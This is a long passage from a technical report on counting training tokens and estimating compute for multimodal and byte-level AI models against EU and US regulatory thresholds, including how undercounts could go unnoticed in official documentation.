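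Counting only targets would lower D by about 2%. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and processed about 17 trillion tokens across both versions. Leaving out 2% of them would remove 340 billion tokens and about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a small part of the roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP total, but it would be enough on its own to pass the EU's lower threshold. In the test case, the same rule would reduce training compute from 2.88 × 10^25 to 2.82 × 10^25 FLOP.

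The missing targets don't seem to have made the models worse. *Apertus* compares models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters trained with and without the rule. The two smaller models performed about as well with the rule as without it, and the largest did better with it on nearly every task.

The 2% figure doesn't cover images and sound, which Apertus 1.5 also takes as input. Xu and colleagues trained the model to predict image and audio tokens only in the first stage of the new training. In the next two stages, the model still took them as input but was trained to predict only text. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the image and audio data in those two stages came to 801 billion of the 2,014 billion tokens in all three. Counting only tokens with a training target would lower D for the new training by less than 40%, because the 801 billion includes captions and transcripts, which did have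 targets.

The developers had evidence that removing these targets would help. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on images paired with captions. Image understanding was best when image tokens were not scored, and far worse than in the other settings when image and text tokens were scored equally. A count of target tokens would leave out the unscored image tokens, even though the model processed them.

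### How the three views treat these tokens

The views disagree only about padding that the chips process:

| Type of position | Count every token processed | Count only work that adds capability | Measure the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that the software skips | Leave out | Leave out | Takes no chip time |
| Masked padding that the chips process | Count | Leave out | Included, unless the utilisation figure omits it |
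| Prompts and other real tokens without a target | Count | Count | Included |
| Separators | Count | Count | Included |

With good packing, the disagreement hardly matters. K2-V2's padding was less than 0.004% of its fine-tuning. Even the 4% in *CodeForge-MA* is within the Frontier Model Forum's 5% allowance for approximations, if the developer makes no others.

Without packing, the choice of whether to count padding can change the total by a factor of 20 or more. If K2-V2's developers had given every fine-tuning document its own window, the three epochs would have taken about 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Leaving out the padding would reduce the figure to less than 4.1 × 10^22. Counting only the 10 billion target tokens in each epoch would reduce it to 1.3 × 10^22, but none of the three views supports counting that way.

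## How images, video and sound are turned into tokens

When a developer trains on text, the tokenizer's output goes straight into the model, so the number of tokens equals the number of positions the model processes. Images, video and sound go through more steps first, each with its own count. In 6ND, D should be the number of positions that reach the main model, the large language model with most of the parameters, because only those positions go through all of its parameters.

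### Images

Most systems start by cutting a picture into small squares called patches. An encoder, a separate network usually much smaller than the main model, turns each patch into a vector. InternVL3.5, a typical family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, takes pictures of 448 × 448 pixels, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Its patches are 14 pixels wide, so each picture is cut into 32 × 32, or 1,024, patches. The system then merges each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one, which leaves 16 × 16, or 256, tokens for the main model.

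Some systems merge more than once. *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes how MiniCPM-V 4.6 joins four neighbouring vectors end to end and uses a small network to compress them into one. The system does this partway through the encoder and again at the end, so the same 1,024 patches become 256 vectors and then 64 tokens.

In InternVL3.5, the number of tokens depends on how many tiles a picture is cut into, so a larger picture doesn't always produce more tokens. Each tile is 448 × 448 pixels and gives 256 tokens, so a picture cut into six tiles gives 1,536. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL keeps the picture whole, and the number of tokens grows with the picture's area. It uses 16-pixel patches and merges them in 2 × 2 blocks, so each token covers 32 × 32 pixels, as *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) explains. A picture of 448 × 448 pixels gives 196 tokens. The previous version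 used 14-pixel patches. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), the change to 16 pixels cut the count for a picture of 896 × 896 pixels from 1,024 tokens to 784, or by 23%.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, compared the InternVL and Qwen families on pictures from 224 pixels wide up to 8K resolution. As the pictures got larger, the number of tokens changed little in InternVL but grew substantially in Qwen. Two developers could therefore train on the same pictures and correctly report very different values of D.

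A resampler produces the same number of tokens for a picture of any size. It has a fixed set of queries, which are vectors learned in training. Each query uses attention to gather information from all the patches and produces one token, so a resampler with 64 queries gives the main model 64 tokens per picture. *RVLM* (2026) notes that resampling weakens the connection between a token and a place in the picture, and that merging on a grid is more common.

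In other systems, the count depends on what the picture shows. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Flash" version in which a small network assigns each tile either 256 tokens or 64. This halved the number of image tokens with almost no loss in performance. To calculate D for such a model, a developer has to record how many tokens each picture produced, because the count can't be worked out from the pictures' sizes.

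Sources can give different numbers of tokens per picture for the same model, depending on what they count. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's open models, gives maximums of 70, 140, 280, 560 and 1,120 tokens per picture. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* lists 64, 121, 256, 529 and 1,089 for the same models. Each of these is the largest square number below the corresponding maximum, so they are probably the counts for square pictures.

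Apertus 1.5, the Swiss model, uses codes instead of continuous vectors. Its image tokenizer replaces each block of 16 × 16 pixels with one entry from a list of 131,072 codes, so a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 1,024 codes. Markers for the start and end of the picture and between rows add about 3% to the sequence. They count toward D because they occupy positions in the sequence like any other token.

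Xu and colleagues chose a newer tokenizer over an older one that used blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. On a sample of their training pictures, the newer one produced an average of 2,080 tokens per picture, compared with 8,372 for the older one. It lost more fine detail, especially in text, and they think this is probably why Apertus 1.5 is relatively weak at reading text in pictures. The lower count correctly reflects the compute the main model uses per picture, which is also about a quarter as much. Using fewer tokens per picture doesn't have to reduce total compute, because developers can train on more pictures, and Xu and colleagues kept the token budget fixed and trained on about four times as many.

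### Video

For video, three choices multiply together:

tokens per second = frames sampled per second × tokens per frame ÷ frames merged into one.

Suppose a ten-second clip has 30 frames a second, each 448 × 448 pixels. The file contains 300 frames, but the developer samples only two per second, which leaves 20. With Qwen3-VL's 32-pixel squares, each frame would give 196 tokens, for a total of 3,920. Merging neighbouring frames in pairs halves that to 1,960, or 196 tokens per second of video.

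*From Overhead to Memory* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL on video sampled at two frames per second, with frames grouped in pairs, at most 196 tokens per pair, and at most 768 frames per video. A one-hour video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, so the model would receive fewer than 1% of them. At 196 tokens per pair, the hour would take about 75,000 tokens, compared with 706,000 if the whole video were sampled at two frames per second.

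Developers handle long videos in different ways. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), on a Google model that represents text and media as vectors, describes sampling one frame per second and then dropping frames to stay within a limit, sometimes by keeping only the first frames and sometimes by taking frames evenly from the whole video. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) describes a resampler that compresses several frames together. It compresses images by up to 16 times and video by up to another 6 times. At the maximum, six frames with 1,024 patches each would become 64 tokens.

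Video sequences also include text. Qwen3-VL puts a text timestamp before each group of frames to give the main model the timing of events. Timestamps usually add few tokens, but their share grows when developers compress the frames heavily. When *From Overhead to Memory* kept only an eighth of the tokens, timestamps took up 41% to 66% of the remaining positions, depending on the test. Counting only image tokens in those tests would miss up to two-thirds of what the main model processed.

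Information can also enter the main model without lengthening the sequence, which leaves D unchanged. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the system takes extra vectors from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the image tokens' vectors in the main model's first three layers.

### Sound

Systems that only need to understand sound usually begin with a spectrogram, which records how strong each pitch is at each moment. An encoder then shortens the sequence. In *OmniVinci* (2025), the 3,000 spectrogram frames of a 30-second clip become 750 vectors, or 25 tokens per second and 90,000 per hour. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that shortens the sequence by a factor of 16, to 6.25 tokens per second or 22,500 per hour. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), about a model from the Korean company Naver, describes an extra module that can reduce 25 vectors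 per second to one.

Systems that generate sound often use a codec, which converts sound into codes and back. The codec divides the recording into short frames and describes each one with entries from numbered lists called codebooks. One code per frame often isn't precise enough, so many codecs use several. The first code identifies the closest match in the first codebook. The codec subtracts that match from the original, describes what is left with a code from the second codebook, and so on.

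Mimi, a widely used speech codec, has frames of 80 milliseconds and eight codebooks, as Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, describe. That makes 12.5 frames per second, or 45,000 per hour, but 360,000 codes. Older codecs often use more frames. The survey *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) lists several with 75 per second. With eight codes per frame, an hour would be

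75 × 8 × 3,600 = 2.16 million codes.

The table shows how much the token count for one hour of sound can vary. For comparison, a transcript of an hour of speech at 150 words per minute would be about 12,000 text tokens.

| What is counted | Per second | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni*, most compressed | 1 | 3,600 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni, input tokens | 6.25 | 22,500 |
| Mimi, frames | 12.5 | 45,000 |
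| *OmniVinci*, input tokens | 25 | 90,000 |
| Apertus 1.5, codes | 40 | 144,000 |
| Mimi, codes | 100 | 360,000 |
| 75 frames with eight codes each | 600 | 2.16 million |

### When each code is a separate position

Whether to count frames or codes depends on how the developer feeds them to the main model.

The simplest arrangement puts all the codes in one long sequence, with the eight codes of the first frame followed by the eight codes of the second, and so on. The main model processes each code at its own position, so every code counts towards D. Developers often avoid this arrangement because the sequences get very long.

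One way to avoid this problem is to use a codec with a single code per frame, so that the number of frames equals the number of codes. Xu and colleagues chose such a codec because it let the training software treat sound exactly like text. These codecs need more frames per second to make up for having fewer codes per frame. *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026) lists one with 50 frames per second and another with 80.

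The other way is to put all the codes of a frame at one position. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a codec with 25 frames per second and 20 codes per frame, or 500 codes per second. The system looks up a vector for each code and adds up the 20 vectors in each frame. A small network then combines every four frames into one vector for the main model, which therefore processes 6.25 positions per second. Counting codes instead of positions would make the sound part of D 80 times too high.

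A model that generates sound also has to predict the codes. In Qwen3.5-Omni, a part called the Talker generates speech. At each step, a small extra module fills in the remaining codes for the current frame, so the Talker doesn't need a separate position for each one. A separate part, the Thinker, processes the input and writes text, so each part needs its own 6ND calculation, as Meena's two parts did.

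The choice between frames and codes can decide whether a model exceeds a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a 400-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion text tokens and 10 million hours of sound, using a codec like Mimi:

| How the main model receives the codes | Sound positions | D | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each code at its own position | 3.6 trillion | 6.6 trillion | 1.58 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Eight codes at one position | 0.45 trillion | 3.45 trillion | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

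Each figure is correct for its design. Both leave out the compute used by the codec and any small modules around the main model. But if the developer used the first design and counted frames, it would report 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took almost twice as much, and the model would appear to be below the EU's upper threshold.

Saloev and colleagues found that Mimi spreads information about the sounds of speech across all eight codebooks. The developer would therefore be wrong to argue, for Mimi, that only the first code in each frame matters much and that the other seven only add detail.

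A codec's specifications are not enough to determine how many codes a language model was trained on. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a language model that the developers trained on codes from only the first eight codebooks of their codec. A regulator would need to know which codes the training software passed to the main model.

### Rates for current models

The table below uses a 448 × 448 pixel image to make the models easier to compare. A dash means the model doesn't accept that kind of input or its documentation doesn't give a clear rate.

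| Model | Tokens for a 448 × 448 picture | Tokens per second of sound | Tokens for video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 196 | — | Up to 196 per second in the test above |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 196 | 6.25 | Under about 650 per second at 720p |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | 196 | 6.25 | 196 for two 448 × 448 frames |
| InternVL3.5 | 256 (64 or 256 in Flash) | — | — |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 64 | — | — |
| Gemma 4 | At most 70 to 1,120, depending on the setting | 25 (some sizes only) | — |
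| Gemini 3 and 4 | Up to 1,120 by default | 25 | 70 per frame by default |
| Apertus 1.5 | 784, plus markers | 40 | — |

The video figure for Qwen3.5-Omni is an upper limit, based on fitting 400 seconds of video at one frame per second into a context of 256,000 tokens.

The Gemini figures come from Google's *Media resolution*, a guide for developers who use the models through its online service. Developers can choose settings that range from 280 to 2,240 tokens per picture and from 70 to 280 per video frame. A second guide, *Understand and count tokens*, gives different rates: 258 tokens for a small picture or for each tile of a larger one, 263 per second of video and 32 per second of sound. At these rates, an hour of sound is 115,200 tokens, compared with 90,000 in the first guide. These rates probably apply to earlier models, since token counts changed with Gemini 3, according to the first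 guide.

Neither guide shows how Google trained Gemini. Customers can choose a resolution for each request, and Google may have used a different mix of resolutions in training. An outsider estimating D could multiply the number of training pictures by 280 or by 1,120, and the results would differ by a factor of four.

Encoder-free models have fewer stages at which tokens could be counted. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 uses a small calculation to convert each patch of 48 × 48 pixels, or each 40-millisecond piece of sound, directly into a single token. The number of tokens therefore equals the number of patches and sound pieces. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes a similar model, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, which uses patches of 40 × 40 pixels.

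### Text rendered as images

Because a picture can take so few tokens, some researchers use software to render text as an image of a page, which the encoder compresses before passing it to the main model. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) found that a model could recover more than ten text tokens for each image token. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* applies the idea to tables in documents, using models such as Gemma 4, which uses 64 tokens for a square picture at its smallest setting.

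DeepSeek-OCR's three smaller settings officially use 64, 100 and 256 tokens per page. *LatentPress* (2026) used the software's own counts of 73, 111 and 273, which include special tokens. The differences of 9, 11 and 17 would fit one marker for each row of the grid and one for the page. At the smallest setting, the official figure leaves out 12% of the tokens. In tests on long documents with the middle setting, *LatentPress* measured a compression of about 6.5 times.

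*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-OCR increasingly long passages at the 256-token setting. In one example, the output was almost perfect for 2,500 text tokens, or about 10 per image token. At 3,000, the model invented half of the first sentence, and at 8,500 the output was meaningless. This is only one example, but it suggests that developers can't keep reducing D by packing more text into each image token without losing the content.

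The saving in training also depends on what the model has to predict. Training a model to transcribe a page requires both the image and the correct text. For a page of 2,500 text tokens at the 256-token setting, the main model processes about 2,750 positions, 10% more than for the text alone. The method saves compute when the text is only context. In a fine-tuning example with a 10,000-token document and a 500-token answer, compressing the document by a factor of 6.5 reduces it to about 1,540 tokens and the total from 10,500 to about 2,040.

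As with a more efficient tokenizer, a developer can report the lower count only if it trained on the shorter sequences. The encoder also requires some extra computation.

### Where to take the count

Coarser tokens, fewer frames and more merging all reduce the number of positions the main model processes, so a lower D is accurate. The reported D is too low when the developer counts at a stage with fewer items than the main model processed.

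Counting too early in the process usually overstates the main model's compute. If a developer trained the 400-billion-parameter model on 10 billion pictures of 448 × 448 pixels, InternVL3.5's method would give 10.2 trillion patches but only 2.56 trillion tokens. Using the patch count in 6ND gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the main model performed 6.1 × 10^24. The higher figure multiplies every patch by 400 billion parameters, but most of the patches' vectors never reach those parameters separately, so it isn't a cautious estimate of the total. The encoder processes the patches with its own parameters, so its compute needs a separate calculation.

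Leaving out images and sound altogether is a bigger risk, because many people think of tokens as pieces of text. A developer could describe its training data by the text alone, and the number would look normal for a language model. The table shows how much this would leave out for models that give a breakdown:

| Training | All tokens | Text-only data | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters (new training) | 4.01 trillion | 2.42 trillion | 60% |
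| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters (new training) | 2.01 trillion | 1.11 trillion | 55% |
| InternVL3.5 (pre-training on mixed data) | 250 billion | About 71 billion | 29% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash (pre-training) | 48 trillion | At least 26 trillion | At least 54% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (pre-training) | 30 trillion | At least 27 trillion | At least 90% |

The figure for InternVL3.5 assumes that Wang and colleagues' 1 to 2.5 ratio of text-only to mixed data is measured in tokens. The figures for MiMo-V2.6 are minimums because they cover only a first stage of training on text, and the second stage may have included more.

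If the test case's 12 trillion tokens had the same share of text as the larger Apertus model's, counting only text would give 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the EU's upper threshold. With InternVL3.5's share, it would give 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

A count of text tokens may or may not include captions and transcripts. The text-only figures for Apertus leave them out, but another developer might include them. InternVL3.5's developers scored only text tokens in pre-training, so a count of its text tokens that included captions would be close to a count of its target tokens.

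## When the encoder does more work than the token count shows

The formula 6ND multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, so it assumes that every token goes through the whole model. In a model with an encoder, no single value of D is right for both parts, because the encoder processes image patches while the language model processes text and the smaller number of image tokens that the encoder passes on.

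The solution is to give each component its own parameters and its own count. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, calculate compute for models with an image encoder as

C = 6 × (N_v × D_v + N × D),

where N_v is the number of parameters in the encoder, D_v is the number of patches it processes, and N and D are the same quantities for the language model. (Their list of definitions swaps N_v and D_v, which doesn't change the product.) Without an encoder, the first term disappears and the formula is 6ND again.

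People who want compute to track capability also have a reason to include the encoder. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, some with encoders and some without. When they included the encoder's compute, adding compute improved both designs at almost the same rate, and the larger models of each kind performed about equally well. Leaving out the encoder's compute would have made the models with encoders look more efficient than they were.

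### When the encoder does most of the work

Suppose an encoder with 6 billion parameters processes a picture as 1,024 patches and merges them into 256 tokens for a language model with 7 billion parameters. If the developer trains both, one picture costs:

- 6 × (6 × 10^9) × 1,024 = 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP in the encoder
- 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 256 = 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP in the language model

The total is 4.8 × 10^13 FLOP, and the encoder does 77% of the work. Three simpler calculations all give the wrong answer:

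| Calculation | FLOP per picture | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Each component with its own count | 4.8 × 10^13 | None |
| Language model only, 256 tokens | 1.1 × 10^13 | 77% too low |
| All 13 billion parameters, 256 tokens | 2.0 × 10^13 | 58% too low |
| All 13 billion parameters, 1,024 patches | 8.0 × 10^13 | 68% too high |

A developer could easily make the second error in good faith, because it would probably describe the model as having 13 billion parameters, and 256 is the correct token count for the language model.

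Errors of this size can put a model on the wrong side of the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Training this model on 2.2 billion pictures would take 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting captions. If the developer counted all 13 billion parameters and 256 tokens per picture, it would report 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That many pictures is realistic, since one of the datasets Shukor and colleagues used has about 2 billion captioned pictures.

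Several published models have encoders this large. *InternVL* (2023) describes the first version of Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL, which had a 6-billion-parameter encoder and an 8-billion-parameter component to connect pictures with language. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (2024) describes InternVL 1.5, which paired a 6-billion-parameter encoder with a 20-billion-parameter language model. The language model received 256 tokens for a picture of 448 × 448 pixels, a quarter as many as the encoder produced. If a developer trained both parts, the encoder would do 55% of the work on each picture.

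In the largest InternVL3.5 model, the encoder and the language model use equal amounts of compute on each image tile. The encoder has 5.5 billion parameters, according to Wang and colleagues. The language model has 235 billion, but it is a mixture of experts, and each token goes through only about 22 billion of them. The encoder has a quarter of the language model's active parameters and processes four times as many positions, so each part takes 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP per tile. The factor of 6 applies to both parts because Wang and colleagues trained all the parameters in pre-training. Larger pictures can have more tiles, up to 13 according to Zhao and colleagues, but each extra tile adds the same amount of compute to both parts.

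The encoder's share of the whole pre-training run is smaller, because text doesn't go through the encoder. The language model processed about 250 billion tokens, using 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. About 179 billion of those tokens were in data that mixed text with images or other media. If all 179 billion had been image tokens, the encoder would have added 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, but the true amount must be lower because the mixed data included captions, questions and answers. Multiplying the advertised 28 billion active parameters by 250 billion tokens, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, gives 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which could be too high or too low depending on how many of the tokens were image tokens.

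Compressing the tokens further increases the encoder's share of the compute. The Flash version of InternVL3.5 reduces some tiles to 64 tokens, but the encoder still processes 1,024 patches for each. With the largest encoder and language model, the encoder would use four times as much compute as the language model on such a tile. A developer that counted only the language model's tokens would calculate a 75% drop in compute per tile, but the actual drop would be 37.5%.

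### When the encoder hardly matters

If the encoder has 0.6 billion parameters and the language model has 72 billion, with the same numbers of patches and tokens, the encoder uses 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP per picture and the language model uses 1.1 × 10^14. The encoder then adds only about 3% to the language model's compute.

*Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) reports that the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen2-VL has about 675 million parameters. The largest version of the model has 72 billion. With four patches per token, training the encoder adds about 4% to the compute for each picture in that version. But Alibaba used the same encoder in much smaller versions. It adds more than a third in the 7-billion-parameter version, and in the 2-billion-parameter version it uses more compute on each picture than the language model does.

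The difference can be far larger in very small models. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Google's T5Gemma 2 with a language encoder and a decoder of 270 million parameters each. A separate vision encoder has 417 million parameters and processes 4,096 patches per image, then averages them into 256 tokens for the language encoder. A forward pass on an image therefore takes about 25 times as many operations in the vision encoder as in the language encoder. The sum for this model would need three terms, because the vision encoder, language encoder and decoder process different numbers of positions.

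Models near the EU's upper threshold are usually much larger, so the encoder adds proportionally less compute. In the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion pictures, the main model performed 6.1 × 10^24 operations. Even a 6-billion-parameter encoder would add only 3.7 × 10^23, or 6%.

### Frozen encoders

Developers often use an already trained encoder and freeze it, meaning they don't update its parameters. *EmbeddingGemma 2* describes this as common in multimodal language models and reports that experiments comparing frozen and trainable encoders have had mixed results. Training the vision encoder helped greatly for the model's own purpose, which is to represent text and media as vectors.

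Freezing part of a model reduces the work in the backward pass, but how much depends on where the frozen part is. A frozen layer in the middle of a model still takes four operations per parameter, because the error has to pass back through it to reach earlier layers.

A picture goes through the encoder first, so there is nothing to train before it. If the whole encoder is frozen, the developer can skip its backward pass, and the encoder takes only the forward pass's two operations per parameter. A frozen language model that comes after a trainable encoder takes four, because the error must pass back through it to reach the encoder. Likewise, if a developer trains only the upper half of an encoder, the lower half takes two operations per parameter and the upper half takes six.

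InternVL's developers used several of these arrangements. According to *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), they prepared the encoder for InternVL 2.5 by first briefly training a small network that connected it to a language model, then training the encoder too. For an earlier version, *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* describes a stage in which they trained the encoder and the connecting network, apparently with the language model frozen.

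The table gives the cost per picture for the 6-billion-parameter encoder and 7-billion-parameter language model, ignoring the small connecting network:

| What the developer trains | Operations per encoder parameter | Operations per language model parameter | FLOP per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 6 | 4.8 × 10^13 |
| Encoder only | 6 | 4 | 4.4 × 10^13 |
| Language model only | 2 | 6 | 2.3 × 10^13 |
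| Connecting network only | 2 | 4 | 1.9 × 10^13 |
| Language model only, using stored encoder output | 0 | 6 | 1.1 × 10^13 |

So freezing this encoder halves the cost of a picture, but the encoder still does slightly more work than the language model.

Erben and colleagues assign four operations to every frozen parameter. Their formula for partly frozen models is

(2 × trainable parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D.

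(The formula needs "trainable" where the paper has "active".) The formula's count for frozen parameters is right for a layer that gradients must pass through, but it is twice the correct value for a frozen encoder with nothing trainable before it. Using one D for the whole model causes a second error in the opposite direction. If D is 256, the formula doubles the operations per encoder parameter but counts only a quarter of the patches, so it gives 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP when only the language model is trained, instead of the correct 2.3 × 10^13.

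Elsewhere, in a case study of fine-tuning, Erben and colleagues use the lower figure, counting two operations per parameter for a frozen reference model that only makes predictions. A frozen encoder does the same kind of work.

### Encoding each picture once

A frozen encoder always gives the same output for the same picture, so developers can run it once per picture and store the vectors. They can't do this with a trainable encoder, because its output changes whenever its parameters do.

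According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters share one frozen encoder with 417 million parameters. Google computed the vectors for each picture in advance and trained the language models on them, "adding no cost to the training of the language models". Google also froze Gemma 4's vision and audio encoders during pre-training, although they have only 150 to 550 million parameters, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*.

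The developer still uses compute to encode the pictures before training starts. Gemma 3's encoder processes 4,096 patches per picture, so a forward pass takes about 3.4 × 10^12 FLOP. Training the 27-billion-parameter language model on the resulting 256 tokens takes 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP, so encoding adds about 8% if the model trains on the picture once. If it trains on the picture four times, the developer can reuse the stored vectors, and encoding adds only 2%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, encoding adds more than 50% if the model trains on the picture once. These figures leave out attention, which would increase the encoder's share because the encoder compares thousands of patches with one another.

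If the encoder's output vectors are stored and reused, the encoder's count should include each picture only once, while the language model's count should include every repeat. Multiplying the encoder's work by the number of epochs would count operations that never ran.

It is less clear whether the one-time encoding counts towards a threshold. The European Commission wants providers to include compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the model learns from these vectors. But Erben and colleagues exclude data preprocessing and work a developer could do at any time without affecting the result. Encoding pictures with a frozen encoder seems to fit that description.

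The same reasoning would exclude a frozen encoder that runs during training, because it produces identical vectors. Yet Erben and colleagues' formula includes frozen parameters. Counting one forward pass each time the encoder runs would treat both cases consistently. A developer that stores the vectors would then report less compute than one that recalculates them every epoch, because it would have run the encoder fewer times.

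### Text models that read bytes

Some text-only language models have a similar structure. They read bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. An English letter usually takes one byte, so a text is several times longer in bytes than in tokens. Running a large model on every byte would take a lot of compute.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes a way to avoid this. A small model groups the bytes into patches, which here are short stretches of text. A much larger model processes the patches, and another small model turns its output back into bytes. The large model accounts for most of the compute, and developers can choose when to run it so that they use more operations on difficult text and fewer on predictable text.

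To see how this affects the count, suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter test case switches to this design. At four bytes per token, its 12 trillion tokens are 48 trillion bytes, repeats included. With an average of six bytes per patch, the large model processes 8 trillion patches. If the two small models have 2 billion parameters in total and each processes every byte, the compute is:

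| Component | Parameters | Positions processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 400 billion | 8 trillion patches | 1.92 × 10^25 |
| Small models | 2 billion | 48 trillion bytes | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Total | 402 billion | | 1.98 × 10^25 |

Here the main risk is that the developer will overstate its compute. If it applies 6ND to all the parameters and all the bytes, it gets 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is almost six times the correct figure and above the thresholds in California and New York. Using the number of patches instead of bytes gives 1.93 × 10^25 FLOP, which is only 2% too low. That shortcut becomes less accurate as the small models grow. If they had 20 billion parameters, it would miss 19% of the total.

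When patch length depends on the text, the developer also can't calculate the number of patches from the number of bytes alone, so it has to record how many patches the large model processed. Later designs that group the text more than once would need another term in the sum for each level, with that level's parameters and number of positions.

### What official advice says about adding components

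Erben and colleagues' advice to the European Commission covers three ways of building a model that handles several kinds of input:

1. Train separate models and combine them before release.
2. Train everything together.
3. Freeze part of an existing model and add new abilities to it.

In the first case, they would add up the compute used to train each model. They would also add up the compute for components that the developer integrates during training, adjusting for frozen parameters.

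This advice counts compute used before the final training run. A frozen encoder takes few operations to run, but training it took compute too, and produced some of the final model's parameters. The Commission's guidelines also include the compute used to produce existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model. In its database, Epoch AI likewise includes the pre-training of models used as components. If several models share an encoder, as three Gemma 3 models do, each model's total should include all of the encoder's training compute, because the thresholds apply to each model separately.

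For models that start from existing parameters, however, Erben and colleagues recommend taking the largest compute total among the original models instead of adding the totals, partly because combining models may not create new abilities. A model built from a trained encoder and a trained language model could fall under either rule. Suppose the encoder took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the language model took 8 × 10^24. The sum is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's upper threshold, while the larger of the two is below it. Adding seems more appropriate here because the encoder lets the language model process pictures, which it couldn't do before.

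None of this specifies how many tokens a developer should use for each component. Erben and colleagues recommend using 6ND separately for each training phase in most cases, but they don't recommend a separate D for each component. They do recognise a related problem with convolutional networks, an older design for processing images. These networks apply the same parameters repeatedly across an image, so the compute depends on the image's size as well as the number of parameters. The same is true of an encoder that applies its parameters to every patch.

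They also allow more detailed calculations when an estimate from chip records differs significantly from 6ND. That could help with the 6-billion-parameter encoder, where 6ND can leave out more than half the work. But a developer needs to know in advance that the formula doesn't fit.

The Commission's general formula still works for models with encoders, as long as the developer counts each component's operations separately. For the illustrative model, each full pass over a picture takes 4.8 × 10^13 FLOP, whether the developer describes the picture as 1,024 patches or 256 tokens.

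## Whether a narrowed count would be noticed

Providers calculate their own training compute. If one of them leaves tokens out, nobody will notice unless they compare the result with something else, such as how long the chips ran. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can get much more of this information than the public, but it usually has to request it.

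The exception is the notification for models above 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has to notify the Commission, give the estimate to two significant figures and describe its estimation method. Otherwise, it only has to keep monitoring its compute.

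In the test case, a developer that counted only unique tokens would get 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.88 × 10^25, so it would send no notification. The AI Office would have to find the error some other way.

### What the AI Office can ask for

The most useful document is the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The AI Office sees a completed form only on request, and it may request only the items it strictly needs. Providers that haven't signed the code don't have to use the form, but the AI Act still requires them to document their training compute and training time.

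The version for the AI Office includes:

- the total number of parameters, to two significant figures
- the size of the training data, to two significant figures, with a definition of the unit (for example tokens, images or hours of video)
- the training time in days, and in chip-days for each type of chip, to at least one significant figure
- the training compute, to two significant figures, and the method used to measure or estimate it
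- the energy used for training
- a description of the training process, with a recommended length of 400 words.

A form filled out honestly for the test case would list 4.0 × 10^11 parameters, 3.0 × 10^12 tokens, 8 × 10^5 H100-days and 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would naturally report 3 trillion tokens because that is how much data it has. But 6 × parameters × tokens is 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the compute on the form, because this calculation leaves out the number of epochs. The form has no field for epochs. Its sample description of training mentions them, but a provider could leave them out of its own description.

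A developer that counted only unique tokens would report 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the result of putting the parameters and data from its form into 6ND. An honest provider's reported compute would not match the same calculation, so this check would make its figure look wrong.

The form also has no fields for the number of steps, the batch size or the sequence length, which together would give D. It has a field for total parameters, but not for the number that each token uses. The language model in the largest InternVL3.5 is a mixture of experts, and using its total as N would make 6ND more than ten times too high, enough to hide a fourfold undercount. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers also document which parameters are active and what utilisation they achieved.

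### What the public can see

The AI Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* asks them to choose a size band for each kind of data:

| Kind of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
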